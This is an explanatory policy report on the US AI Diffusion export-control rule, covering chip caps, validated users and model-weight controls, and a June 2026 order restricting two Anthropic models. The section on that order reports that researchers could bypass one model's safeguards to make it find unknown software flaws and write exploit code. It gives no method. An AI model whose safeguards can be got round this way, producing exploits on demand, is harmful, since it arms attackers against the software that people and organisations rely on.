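| Universal users | 7% of 9 million H100s | 9,970 | 630,000 |
| Small orders | 20 buyers × 3 years × 26.9 million TPP | 1,614 | 102,000 |
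| Earlier stock | Assumed | 158 | 10,000 |
| **Ceiling** | | **23,450** | **1,482,000** |

The ceiling is almost 30 times the country allocation, and validated users account for more than 85% of it. The ceiling is still too low as a limit on all AI hardware because it excludes gaming chips and chips below the control threshold.

The "country cap" limited how much computing power BIS would license to buyers without validated status, not the total a country could have. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) made a common mistake when it concluded that the rule would limit most countries to a fraction of the AI computing power of one top American company. A single company with national validated status, which the same article describes, could have had more than six times the country allocation by 2027.

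The allocation would have mattered much more in a country with no validated users. If such a country also had no assurances, three regular small buyers and an earlier stock of 1,000 H100s, its ceiling would have been about 66,000 H100s, with three-quarters coming from the allocation. Patel and colleagues therefore expected the cap to hold back countries with few validated users.

A ceiling also did not predict how much compute a country would have, because the country might lack the electricity, money or customers to fill its data centres, and BIS could refuse to validate a company or later revoke its status. BIS set no limit on the number of national users, so the limit on the largest countries would have depended on how many users BIS was willing to approve, which the published figures did not show.

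### The same cap in newer chips

Because BIS set the allocation in TPP, fewer chips fit under it as each chip becomes more powerful. CSIS used SemiAnalysis's figures to convert the allocation into Nvidia's B200 and GB300 chips:

| Chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Number that fits in the allocation | Total TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 50,000 | 790 million |
| B200 | 36,000 | 22,000 | 790 million |
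| GB300 | 60,000 | 13,200 | 790 million |

A data centre with 22,000 B200s has the same total processing performance (TPP) as one with 50,000 H100s, and it probably needs less space and electricity. Converting the cap from H100s to B200s therefore shows that Tier 2 countries would have fewer chips, but not that they would have less computing power. CSIS, however, described the cap as shrinking and said it would leave these countries with less computing power in practice.

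Counting chips can also understate the allocation. CSIS wrote that it was more than double the computing power used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, because OpenAI had reportedly used about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. But an A100 has a TPP of only about 5,000, so by BIS's measure the allocation was more than six times as powerful as that cluster.

Switching to GB300s, however, could have reduced the computing a country got from its allocation, because TPP is based only on the bit length at which a chip scores highest. The GB300 has a much higher TPP than the B200 mainly because it is faster with 4-bit numbers, but it is only slightly faster with 8-bit numbers. A company that trained its models with 8-bit numbers would have got roughly a third less computing from an allocation used for GB300s than from one used for B200s.

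A fixed cap shrinks relative to frontier clusters as developers build larger ones, so a country could fall behind without losing any chips. BIS's schedule of national allowances shows how quickly it expected the gap to grow. If those allowances were 12 months behind the frontier, the allowance for early 2026 (120,000 H100s) implies BIS's estimate of a frontier cluster in early 2025, and the allowance for early 2027 (320,000) implies its estimate for early 2026. The country allocation was about 42% of the earlier cluster and 16% of the later one.

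Patel and colleagues wrote that the allocation would freeze a country's available computing power while chips elsewhere improved. A government that wanted its hospitals to use existing AI models might not have minded, but if it wanted a domestic company to train a leading model, that company would have needed validated status. Even then, BIS intended the company to stay a generation behind.

### What validated users had to accept

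Applicants had to satisfy four government departments (Commerce, State, Defense and Energy) and meet 19 requirements, most of which applied to both universal and national users.

**Ownership and business ties.** A company could not have ties, including joint research, to military or intelligence organisations covered by US export restrictions. It had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment made by companies from Tier 3. It also had to tell BIS about any joint ventures with such companies and any investments they held in it, except very small stakes if it was listed on a Tier 1 stock exchange. CSIS expected these conditions to be costly in Tier 2, where many companies had bought Chinese networking equipment because it was cheap.

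Without BIS's permission, a validated user could not train the most advanced closed models outside Tier 1, or rent out chips for that purpose to companies from outside Tier 1. It could rent out chips for running trained models and let customers use models over the internet. It also had to prevent uses that enabled human rights abuses, such as unlawful surveillance.

Data centres had to meet security standards based on FedRAMP High, the US government's requirements for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside organisation had to confirm compliance every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and each site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion-detection system with a 15-minute response time. Companies also had to plan for the possible seizure of their chips, vet staff who could enter unescorted, and report within 30 days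 any theft or tampering during shipment.

Twice a year, a validated user had to report to BIS on its chips at each facility, including those it had lost, resold or moved. One provision set the deadlines at 15 January and 15 July, and another at 1 February and 1 August. Users had to keep their records for five years and let BIS inspect them. A universal user also had to give 180 days' notice before chips went to a new data centre, and 60 days' notice before it moved chips between countries.

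National users had extra duties. They had to give BIS a list of their customers, and applicants had to explain how they would prove that chips had not left the approved country. BIS suggested measuring "ping times", the time a signal takes to travel to a nearby secure server and back. A long delay would be a sign that a chip was farther away than its owner claimed.

One of the FedRAMP High controls requires data centres to be in places under US jurisdiction, so Glueck argued that no data centre abroad could meet the security conditions. BIS had asked for compliance "consistent with" the FedRAMP High requirements and certified as appropriate for the rule, which left room to drop a condition that made no sense for a foreign site. But the rule did not include that exemption, and a company about to spend billions of dollars on a data centre would have wanted it in writing. Glueck's objection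 about cost is harder to answer. He wrote that thousands of existing commercial data centres did not meet these standards and had no commercial reason to.

### Whether the rule favoured the largest US cloud companies

Patel and colleagues wrote that the limits were "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google", meaning that the companies had bent the regulation to their own advantage. The charge rests partly on the ratios, which let a company with 10 million H100s place 700,000 in one Tier 2 country, while a company with one million could place only 70,000. Patel and colleagues also found that the big American cloud companies already kept well over half of their chips in the United States and more than three-quarters in Tier 1, so the two broader ratios would have done little to restrict them.

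The approval process also favoured applicants for universal status. BIS aimed to decide their applications within 30 days of receiving a complete submission and promised not to add requirements beyond the published list. It set no such target for national status and kept the right to add requirements depending on the country.

CSIS explained that a delay could be very damaging because developers often borrow heavily to build data centres and rely on early rent to repay the loans. An owner in Malaysia that was still waiting for national status could not fill its own racks with chips, and might have had to lease the building to an American company that already had universal status. CSIS expected this to make Tier 2 countries more dependent on such companies, because customers find it expensive to move their data and software to another provider.

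The ratios did not help every American cloud company. Patel and colleagues calculated that Microsoft's plans in Malaysia would take it to the limit and that Oracle was far over it. CSIS reported that Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion there. Oracle's Glueck therefore had a commercial reason to object, but his main argument does not depend on the company's position. He argued that a given number of chips in a country was either dangerous or not. He pointed out that chips used for gaming or office software in the United States would raise the number a company could send abroad, even though they had nothing to do with the risk there.

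The White House defended universal status as a way for trusted companies to expand quickly while "keeping frontier training at home". This partly answers Glueck. The ratios were meant to keep most of each company's computing power in the United States and its partner countries, and a percentage does that even as the company grows. BIS relied on other rules to make the chips abroad safe, requiring universal users to secure their sites and get permission before training the most advanced closed models there. But BIS had justified the national allowances by the size of cluster that would be dangerous, and it never explained why that reasoning should not also limit a universal user with 700,000 H100s in one country.

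Foreign companies could also have deployed more chips under the rule than the charge of regulatory capture implies. By 2027, a company with national status could have had 320,000 H100s in one country. A company with universal status could have exceeded that number there only if it owned more than about 4.6 million worldwide. Oracle could in principle have applied for national status in Malaysia too, but it would then have needed a separate approval for every other country where it wanted the same treatment.

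There is stronger evidence that the largest companies would have benefited from the rule than that they shaped it. Patel and colleagues showed which companies stood to gain, but not that those companies had asked for the ratios. Glueck complained that BIS had not consulted the industry, while the White House said that officials had spent ten months talking to companies, Congress and allied governments. Glueck also said that supporters of the rule had told the industry it would protect American cloud companies from foreign competition, and replied that the companies did not need the help.

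## How the model-weight control worked

A large cluster is dangerous mainly because of the model it can train, so the rule also controlled where developers could send the trained model's weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a new entry on the Commerce Control List, 4E091, which covers "'parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10²⁶ or more 'operations'". Parameters are the values a model learns in training, and BIS treated the word as another name for weights. Notes under the entry's heading exempted published weights and some closed ones.

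### Counting training operations

Developers had to count operations toward the 10²⁶ threshold from the main stage of training and any later stage, such as fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular purpose. They could leave out data collection and curation.

BIS illustrated the count with a network of a single layer. For each item of training data, the model first produces an output, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. It then works backwards to find out how each parameter should change, which takes twice as many operations. That makes six operations per parameter for each item of data:

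Training operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of data items

For a language model, the data items are tokens, the words and word fragments it processes. By this formula, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well under the threshold. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so that model would have been controlled.

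One buyer with a country's whole allocation of 50,000 H100s could have crossed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about two months, assuming the chips ran at 40% of their top 16-bit speed. BIS expected the allocation to support only models "short of the frontier". At the same speed, the 1,700 H100s allowed under the small-order exception would have needed almost five years.

BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations partly because controls on smaller models would have come too late. Developers already stored the weights of such models around the world, and foreign companies offered similar ones. Government experts also expected the next generation of models, trained with about that many operations, to make activities that threatened US security much easier.

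### Who could receive controlled weights

A company needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country. The rule had no allocation for weights and no small-order exception. BIS considered even one leak unacceptable, because a terrorist group that obtained the weights could keep the model's full abilities permanently and pass on copies.

BIS described the default for licence applications in three ways. In one passage of its introduction, it said it would presume denial for every application. In another, it said it would presume approval for destinations in Tier 1 and denial for the rest. The regulation itself, which AGORA reproduces, applied the presumption of denial to recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent outside Tier 1, and gave no default for anyone else. A Swiss bank could therefore expect a refusal even if it planned to keep its copy of a controlled model in Germany,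 because Switzerland was outside Tier 1.

Companies with their headquarters and ultimate parent in Tier 1 could receive model weights without a licence, under the same exception that covered their chips. They could store the weights anywhere outside Tier 3 if the data centre met the security standards for validated end users, though it did not need validated status itself. BIS had described these storage conditions as a safeguard for places with a heightened risk of diversion, but under the exception's wording they applied in Tier 1 countries such as Spain as well as in Tier 2 countries such as Portugal. Companies had until January 2026 to meet them.

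Some of these standards dealt with theft of weights. A company had to keep controlled weights on devices that held no other organisation's data. It also had to work out how fast each connection to the weights needed to send data, monitor the rate and block anything faster. If a connection was fast enough for a thief to copy the weights in six months or less, the company could offer access only through a narrow interface that it had secured against extraction.

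A trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each take up two terabytes. A thief would need a connection that sent about 127 kilobytes per second to copy that much in six months. A chat service that sends 200 characters per second to each of a thousand simultaneous users exceeds that rate, so a popular model would have needed the narrow interface, which such services generally have already.

If validated users stored controlled weights outside Tier 1, they also had to use data centres that a Tier 1 company owned or operated. An Emirati company with national status could therefore have installed hundreds of thousands of chips in a data centre, but it could not have stored the weights of a leading American model there unless a Tier 1 company owned or operated the site.

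US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Without an exemption, an American developer would have needed a licence to share controlled model weights with an Indian engineer in its San Francisco office. BIS therefore exempted permanent, regular employees of companies headquartered in Tier 1.

### The moving floor

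BIS saw little point in guarding a closed model if anyone could download a better one. It therefore exempted closed models that used less training compute than a developer would need to match the best published model. Applying this exemption took four steps:

1. Identify the most capable model with published weights, using "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" (standard tests of AI models).
2. Estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. This number is the floor.
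3. Compare the floor with 10²⁶ and take the higher number as the threshold.
4. Count the closed model's training operations. If they are below the threshold, its weights need no licence under 4E091.

BIS added that the floor "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so a developer whose model had become exempt would not lose the exemption if someone later found a more efficient way to train.

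Suppose three American companies have closed models. Model A took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, Model B took 3 × 10²⁶ and Model C took 8 × 10²⁶.

| Event | Floor | Threshold | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule begins | 0.5 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled |
| A stronger open model appears | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | Exempt | Controlled | Controlled |
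| An even stronger open model appears | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | Exempt | Exempt | Controlled |
| Researchers publish a method that halves the compute needed | Still 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | Exempt | Exempt | Controlled |

The threshold depends on the order of events. If the researchers had published their method before the stronger open model appeared, that model's floor would have been only 2.5 × 10²⁶, and Model B would have remained controlled. An open model from a very efficient developer might not have moved the threshold at all. If the developer had also published a way to reach the same level with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would have stayed at 10²⁶, even if the model outscored all three closed ones.

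In its introduction, BIS described the exemption more simply, as covering closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". The binding text compared training compute, so it could exempt a closed model that was better than any open one, or even the best model in the world, if its developer's techniques were good enough. BIS itself observed that closed developers had private techniques that got more capability out of the same compute.

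Two analysts could also have disagreed about the floor, because BIS named no benchmarks and gave no method for combining them. BIS expected the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy to publish technical opinions that companies could rely on. A company could also ask BIS to classify its model.

### Open weights, fine-tuning and foreign models

A developer could publish its weights without a licence, however much compute it had used to train them, but would have needed a licence to send the same weights privately to one Swiss customer. Publication would also have made the weights available in China, and could have raised the compute threshold above which other developers' closed models needed a licence.

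BIS said this difference reflected its judgement of the models available in early 2025. It knew of no open model above 10²⁶ operations, and it thought the best closed models were stronger. Open weights also let small research groups study safety and build defences, and let small companies develop products such as translation software. BIS said these benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and that the government would keep watching.

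Companies often fine-tune open models and keep the result private. BIS left these derived models uncontrolled unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the floor, whichever was higher. Suppose the floor is no higher than 10²⁶ and a company downloads an open model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If the company adds 2 × 10²⁵, the total passes 10²⁶ but the new model is exempt. If it adds 3 × 10²⁵ and keeps the weights private, it needs a licence to export them. BIS gave the first limit as 2 × 10²⁵ in its introduction, but it probably intended the figure in the regulation, which is exactly a quarter of 10²⁶.

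A different 25% limit applied to fine-tuning controlled models. Validated users needed permission to train such models outside Tier 1, but they could fine-tune one there using up to 25% of the operations used in its original training. For example, an American company with universal status could have used up to 5 × 10²⁵ operations in Malaysia to fine-tune a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. The limit was a condition of validated status and gave no general permission to fine-tune.

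The control also covered foreign models. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule by treating a data centre as a kind of factory and the weights as its product. If the data centre used US-controlled chips, any closed weights it produced above the threshold were controlled too, wherever the developer was. They stayed controlled even after further training on other chips. The rule would not have covered a developer that used only chips outside US jurisdiction, but BIS believed that nobody could reach 10²⁶ operations without advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers relied on advanced chips made with US technology.

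A Polish company that trained a controlled model in Warsaw on Nvidia chips could have sent the weights to a German company under the exception, provided the German company stored them securely. But it would have needed a licence to send them to its own office in Berlin, and officials would have presumed denial because its headquarters were in Poland.

American cloud companies had to watch for a similar problem with customers in the US. A cloud company that trains a model for a customer hands over the weights at the end. If the customer was the US subsidiary of an Indian group, for example, BIS wanted the cloud company to ask whether the weights would go abroad, and warned that it might be aiding a violation if it didn't ask.

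BIS did not restrict remote use of models. It told validated users that it would restrict such use, or the rental of chips for running models, only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing inside the United States.

### Training compute as a measure of capability

BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures as they became available. Compute is more practical than test scores because developers decide how much to use before training starts, so they can tell by then whether a model will need a licence. BIS also cited research showing that, for a given model design, more compute generally produces a better model, but compute becomes a less reliable proxy as designs and training methods change.

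**Distillation** means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A student can acquire much of its teacher's ability with far less compute, so developers could easily have avoided the threshold if only the student's own training operations counted. BIS tried to prevent this. If more than 10% of those operations used unpublished data from one closed teacher, the developer also had to count the operations that produced the data and all those that had trained the teacher.

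Suppose a student model takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, half of them on text generated by a closed teacher model. Training the teacher took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and generating the text took another 10²⁴. The total is 1.11 × 10²⁶, so the student is controlled. If only 8% of the student's training used the teacher's text, the total would be 2 × 10²⁵ and the student would not be controlled. The teacher's training would also not count if the teacher's weights or the generated text were public.

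The provision would also have covered some weak models. If a small model for phones was distilled from a controlled model, the operations used to train the controlled model would have counted toward the small model's total. The small model would then have been controlled itself, even if many free models were better, and a company that installed it on customers' phones abroad would have been exporting controlled weights. The provision would have been hard to enforce, because a company that distils a competitor's model through an interface may not know how much compute the competitor used.

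Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. If efficiency doubled every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would need only 1.25 × 10²⁵ three years later. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was designed to catch. The moving floor could only raise the threshold, so it kept the rule from controlling models that no longer mattered but did not extend it to dangerous models that took little compute to train.

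The threshold also left out the compute that a model uses after training. Many models now reason at length before they answer, and they often do better with more time. A model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations could therefore outperform one trained with just over 10²⁶ if it reasoned for longer. The training that teaches a model to reason this way did count. Much of that training uses practice answers that the model generates itself, and under a literal reading of the distillation provision, the compute used to generate them also counted once they made up more than 10% of training.

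In late 2026, the best open-weight models were Chinese and trailed the strongest closed models by some months. BIS had expected foreign developers to keep releasing stronger models, which is why it aimed the control only at the frontier. The control could therefore have kept companies in other countries from getting private copies of the newest American models, but they could have downloaded something comparable within the year. Whether older American models then became exempt would have depended on how much compute Chinese developers used to match them. If a Chinese company had published a strong model and a way to train it with little compute, its American competitors' weaker models could have remained under US control.

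These weaknesses would matter less if the threshold had served only to select models for closer examination. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations was very likely to be among the most capable in January 2025, and officials could then have tested what it could do. But the rule did not require them to test a model's abilities before applying the presumption of denial.

### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

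The US government took a very different approach in June 2026, when it restricted two models from the American developer Anthropic. It used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions without changing the published regulations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which is dated 12 June, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic needed a licence before it gave any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models.

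Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig said that Anthropic's other models stayed available and called the order the first known use of export controls of this kind.

The government was reportedly worried about cyberattacks. Another American company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass Fable's safeguards and get it to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

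On 26 June, Lutnick eased the order to let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 (letter quoted in Reddie, 2026). Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed restricted. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick wrote that neither model still needed a licence (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

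| | 2025 rule | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricted | Copies of closed weights | The models themselves, including use over the internet |
| Which models | Any above the compute threshold | Two models from one company |
| Close allies | Exempt if they stored the weights securely | Restricted like all other countries |
| The developer's foreign staff | Permanent employees exempt | Restricted until 26 June for Mythos 5 and 30 June for Fable 5 |
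| Time to comply | Four months | None |

Allies fared worse under the order than they would have under the 2025 rule. The rule would have let a Canadian company hold its own copy of a controlled model without a licence, while the order barred it from using Fable at all. The partial exemption of 26 June helped American organisations first. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

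Mayer Brown also questioned the legal basis. Commerce relied on a provision about foreign military intelligence and on its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies. The firm accepted that the models' reported abilities gave officials grounds for concern about foreign military-intelligence services. But the military-intelligence provision was tied to specific countries, including China and Russia, and Commerce had used it to restrict every foreigner. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Members of Congress had proposed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests they thought it lacked that power. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is unsettled whether an AI company "exports" anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt.

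Entry 4E091 was still in the regulations at the time, although BIS was not enforcing it and would remove it in November. BIS had designed it on the assumption that a developer's safeguards would hold as long as outsiders could reach the model only through an interface, and that thieves who had the weights could remove those safeguards more easily. The researchers had reportedly bypassed the safeguards without the weights, so limiting where Anthropic stored its files would not have stopped them.

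Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could make any future control more predictable by publishing it in a temporary category of the Commerce Control List, once officials had identified the technical features that concerned them. For a danger like the one reported in June, those features would have to include what a model can do and how easily users can bypass its safeguards. BIS could not have determined either from the number of operations used to train the model.

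## Whether limiting chips limits who has advanced AI

BIS controlled chips and weights to influence where developers would build the most capable AI and which governments could oversee them. Its reasoning had four premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI needs large clusters of advanced chips.
2. The United States and its partners control the supply of those chips.
3. Buyers who are refused those chips cannot get equivalents elsewhere.
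4. Chips stay where BIS licensed them.
5. Therefore, caps on chips shape which countries have advanced AI.

The day after BIS issued the rule, Heim (2025) explained the case for it in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND. The government wanted to keep the United States and its partners ahead in AI, manage the security risks, and let useful AI spread. These aims seem to conflict, but Heim wrote that officials hoped to pursue all three at once by controlling access to computing power.

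Heim expanded on the argument in a podcast that week, *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025). Like Sastry and colleagues, he saw computing power as the ingredient of AI that officials could control, though not necessarily the most important one. Limiting chips would constrain both training and running models, since developers need chips for both. Heim expected most countries to carry on as usual, because hardly anyone there had planned a cluster of 100,000 chips and American cloud companies already served much of the world.

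On this view, the caps only had to make building a frontier AI industry outside the partner countries slower and more expensive, not impossible.

### Premise 1: advanced AI needs large clusters

In its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework*, the think tank IAPS told BIS that computing power was a key bottleneck for every major AI company in both developing and deploying AI systems. A week after BIS issued the rule, a Chinese company gave critics a reason to doubt this.

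On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, and published its weights. Goujon and colleagues judged R1 comparable to OpenAI's o1, which had introduced this approach four months earlier. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1. Nebius, a cloud company outside China, offered R1 for only slightly more than DeepSeek did, so the low price probably came mainly from an efficient design rather than subsidies.

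DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3. Janet Egan, of the think tank CNAS, said on Frazier and colleagues' podcast that the company reportedly trained V3 on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips for about $6 million. That cost covers only the final training run, not the earlier experiments. The H800 was Nvidia's modified version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but about the same TPP.

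The caps would have done little to restrict a project of this kind. A cluster of 2,000 H800s would have used 4% of a Tier 2 country's allocation, and is only slightly larger than the 1,700 H100-equivalents that one buyer could have received each year without a licence. A Portuguese or Indian company with DeepSeek's skills could have trained a similar model while the rule was in force.

Heim thought DeepSeek's efficiency gains might continue a long trend of developers getting more out of the same computing power every year. Goujon and colleagues added that better algorithms complement large clusters, because a competitor with more chips can adopt the same techniques and build a more powerful model. OpenAI had also found that o1 did better when it used more computing power on each question.

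Heim gives another reply in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), which compares chips to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can make one excellent product, but it cannot make many units or develop several other products at once. Similarly, a country short of chips can train a competitive model, since American companies used only a fraction of their chips to train frontier models. But it will have fewer leading companies, run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. DeepSeek's experience supports this. Its app topped download charts outside China in late January, but Goujon and colleagues found that its growth soon stalled because the company lacked the computing power to serve all its new users.

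Chinese developers were still short of computing power in 2026. In written testimony to a congressional committee that April, Kyle Chan blamed both US export controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Some of the shortage would therefore have remained even without the controls.

Even so, Chinese models stayed close to American ones. Heim had predicted in spring 2025 that they would probably catch up that year, and *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, a commentary from the think tank CEPA, described the two countries' models as "closing in on parity" in 2026. Large clusters seem to matter for reaching a new level of capability first and for serving many users, but they matter much less to a developer who is content to be some months behind. DeepSeek's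 success does not show that a typical Tier 2 country could have done the same, because China had far more than 50,000 advanced chips and many more AI engineers than most Tier 2 countries.

### Premise 2: the United States and its partners control the supply

Heim pointed out that all the leading AI chips were American products made with American tools, and that the other countries essential to making them were in Tier 1. Egan thought the supply chain was too specialised for anyone to replace it soon. She compared it with critical minerals, where the United States had complained about its dependence on China for eight or nine years without doing much to reduce that dependence.

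Goujon and colleagues were less confident that the controls would hold back Chinese production. China could not buy the newest lithography machines, but its factories could still make fairly advanced chips by using older machines to print each layer in several steps. This method produces more defective chips, but SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had reportedly raised the usable share of Huawei's AI chips from 20% to 40% in a year. The Dutch and Japanese governments still let their companies service the machines that Chinese factories already had. Huawei also had time to stockpile the special memory its chips need, because the press reported a planned US restriction about six months before BIS imposed it.

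The biggest known failure of the controls happened in Taiwan, a Tier 1 country. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, produced about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing) for Huawei, which had ordered them through another Chinese company. According to RAND's commentary, their total computing power was about 1 million H100-equivalents, equal to the combined allocations of 20 Tier 2 countries. Caps on Tier 2 countries would not have prevented this, and BIS responded with a separate rule for chip manufacturers.

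Despite these gaps, China made only a small share of the world's AI computing power. CSIS cited a projection that China would produce 1.8 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of 2025. American companies were expected to have 14.3 million AI chips in the United States alone, most of them considerably more powerful.

The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *China's AI Chip Deficit* compared Huawei with Nvidia using assumptions meant to be generous to Huawei. The last column below is derived from the other figures and assumes that Huawei's average chip does not become more powerful.

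| Year | Huawei's assumed output of AI chips | Share of Nvidia's total computing power | Nvidia's implied output (2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | 5% | 1 |
| 2026 | 2 million | 4% | 3.1 |
| 2027 | 4 million | 2% | 12.5 |

Huawei's share falls in this projection because Nvidia's output grows more than twelvefold in two years. If Nvidia's output grew only fivefold, as Huawei's does, Huawei's share would stay at 5%. That share would still be small, but holding steady would weaken the claim that Huawei must fall further behind.

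CFR described 800,000 chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimate, although CSIS had already published a projection of 1.8 million. The larger figure may include chips from earlier years. By either figure, the United States and its partners controlled most of the supply, which the rule depended on.

### Premise 3: refused buyers cannot get equivalents

A buyer without access to Nvidia's chips might settle for Huawei's, which are less powerful. CSIS reported that Huawei's 910B could perform 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best Blackwell chip. The newer 910C narrowed the gap, but RAND's commentary estimated that it might take 300,000 of them to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. The larger cluster would use more electricity and be harder to run, and Huawei's software was not as good as Nvidia's. A government with cheap power and modest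 plans might accept these drawbacks if Huawei had chips to spare.

In early 2025, Chinese AI chips were apparently rare outside China. Heim said that a colleague at RAND had looked for them in data centres around the world and found few. CSIS noted that only two of the 263 AI models whose hardware was known had used Huawei's Ascend chips. Goujon and colleagues found that Huawei was building data centres abroad, especially in the Middle East and North Africa, but that none had the hardware for AI. They said US policy assumed that SMIC would struggle to meet demand within China, leaving little for export.

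The gap in quality remained in 2026. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute think tank, estimated that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the difference could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, was still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Huawei planned to start selling its next chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

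This evidence shows that Huawei was exporting very little, but it doesn't fully show what buyers would have done if they had been refused Nvidia chips. Most buyers in Tier 2 could still get Nvidia chips throughout this period, so few had a reason to look for a worse alternative.

### Premise 4: chips stay where BIS licensed them

Estimates of smuggling are uncertain because smugglers hide what they do. According to RAND's commentary, even the highest estimates were typically in the tens of thousands of chips. That is far fewer than the million H100-equivalents that Huawei got from TSMC, but similar to one Tier 2 country's entire allocation. Smuggling on this scale could therefore make a country's official total badly wrong even if it did little to ease China's shortage.

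Egan doubted that BIS had the staff and money to enforce the rule, since it was already struggling with its existing work. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, said in ChinaTalk's podcast *AI Diffusion Export Controls* that diverted chips were very hard to find without a record of where all the chips were, and that only a scheme like the new rule could provide one. The AI developer Anthropic told the government in 2025 that delaying the rule would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries. BIS never began to collect the regular reports that the rule required, so nobody knows whether they would have exposed much diversion.

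Remote access is a bigger problem for the argument, because a company that BIS would have refused can use a chip without moving it from an approved data centre. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told ChinaTalk that ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, was a leading customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. CSIS expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its supporting equipment, that could power about 450,000 H100s, nine times Malaysia's allocation. The number would be lower if ByteDance used some of the capacity for ordinary services such as video.

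Heim acknowledged that the rule barely addressed remote access, apart from its limits on renting out chips for training. BIS issued a separate rule on remote access in November 2026.

The effect of a cap also depends on who has other ways to get computing power. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, analysed a similar problem, in which a developer considers withholding a powerful AI model from the public. Withholding delays only those who have no other route to something equivalent. In Commey's model, the probability that someone still has no substitute after *t* years is:

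P(no substitute) = e^(−λt)

Here λ is the rate at which that kind of person or organisation finds substitutes. Commey uses illustrative rates of 0.95 per year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. At these rates, an adversary would have a 15% chance of still lacking a substitute after two years, and a defender 25%.

The same could happen with chips. A Chinese technology company with ample money and contacts abroad might find other computing power sooner than a Portuguese hospital that followed the rules. The cap would then delay the hospital longer than the company BIS was worried about. Delaying the company for even a few months might still justify the hospital's longer delay. To decide, officials would need estimates of both delays. Commey's rates don't provide them, because they are assumptions about models, not measurements of access to chips.

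### Conclusion: training advanced AI and using it

The claim that chip caps affect which countries "have" advanced AI could mean that the caps limit who can train frontier models or who can use them. The argument that they limit training is much stronger.

To train a frontier model, a company needs control of a large cluster for months. By BIS's estimates, a Tier 2 country's allocation would have been about 16% the size of a frontier cluster by early 2026. Without a validated user, the country's developers would have struggled to keep up, although they could still have trained smaller models.

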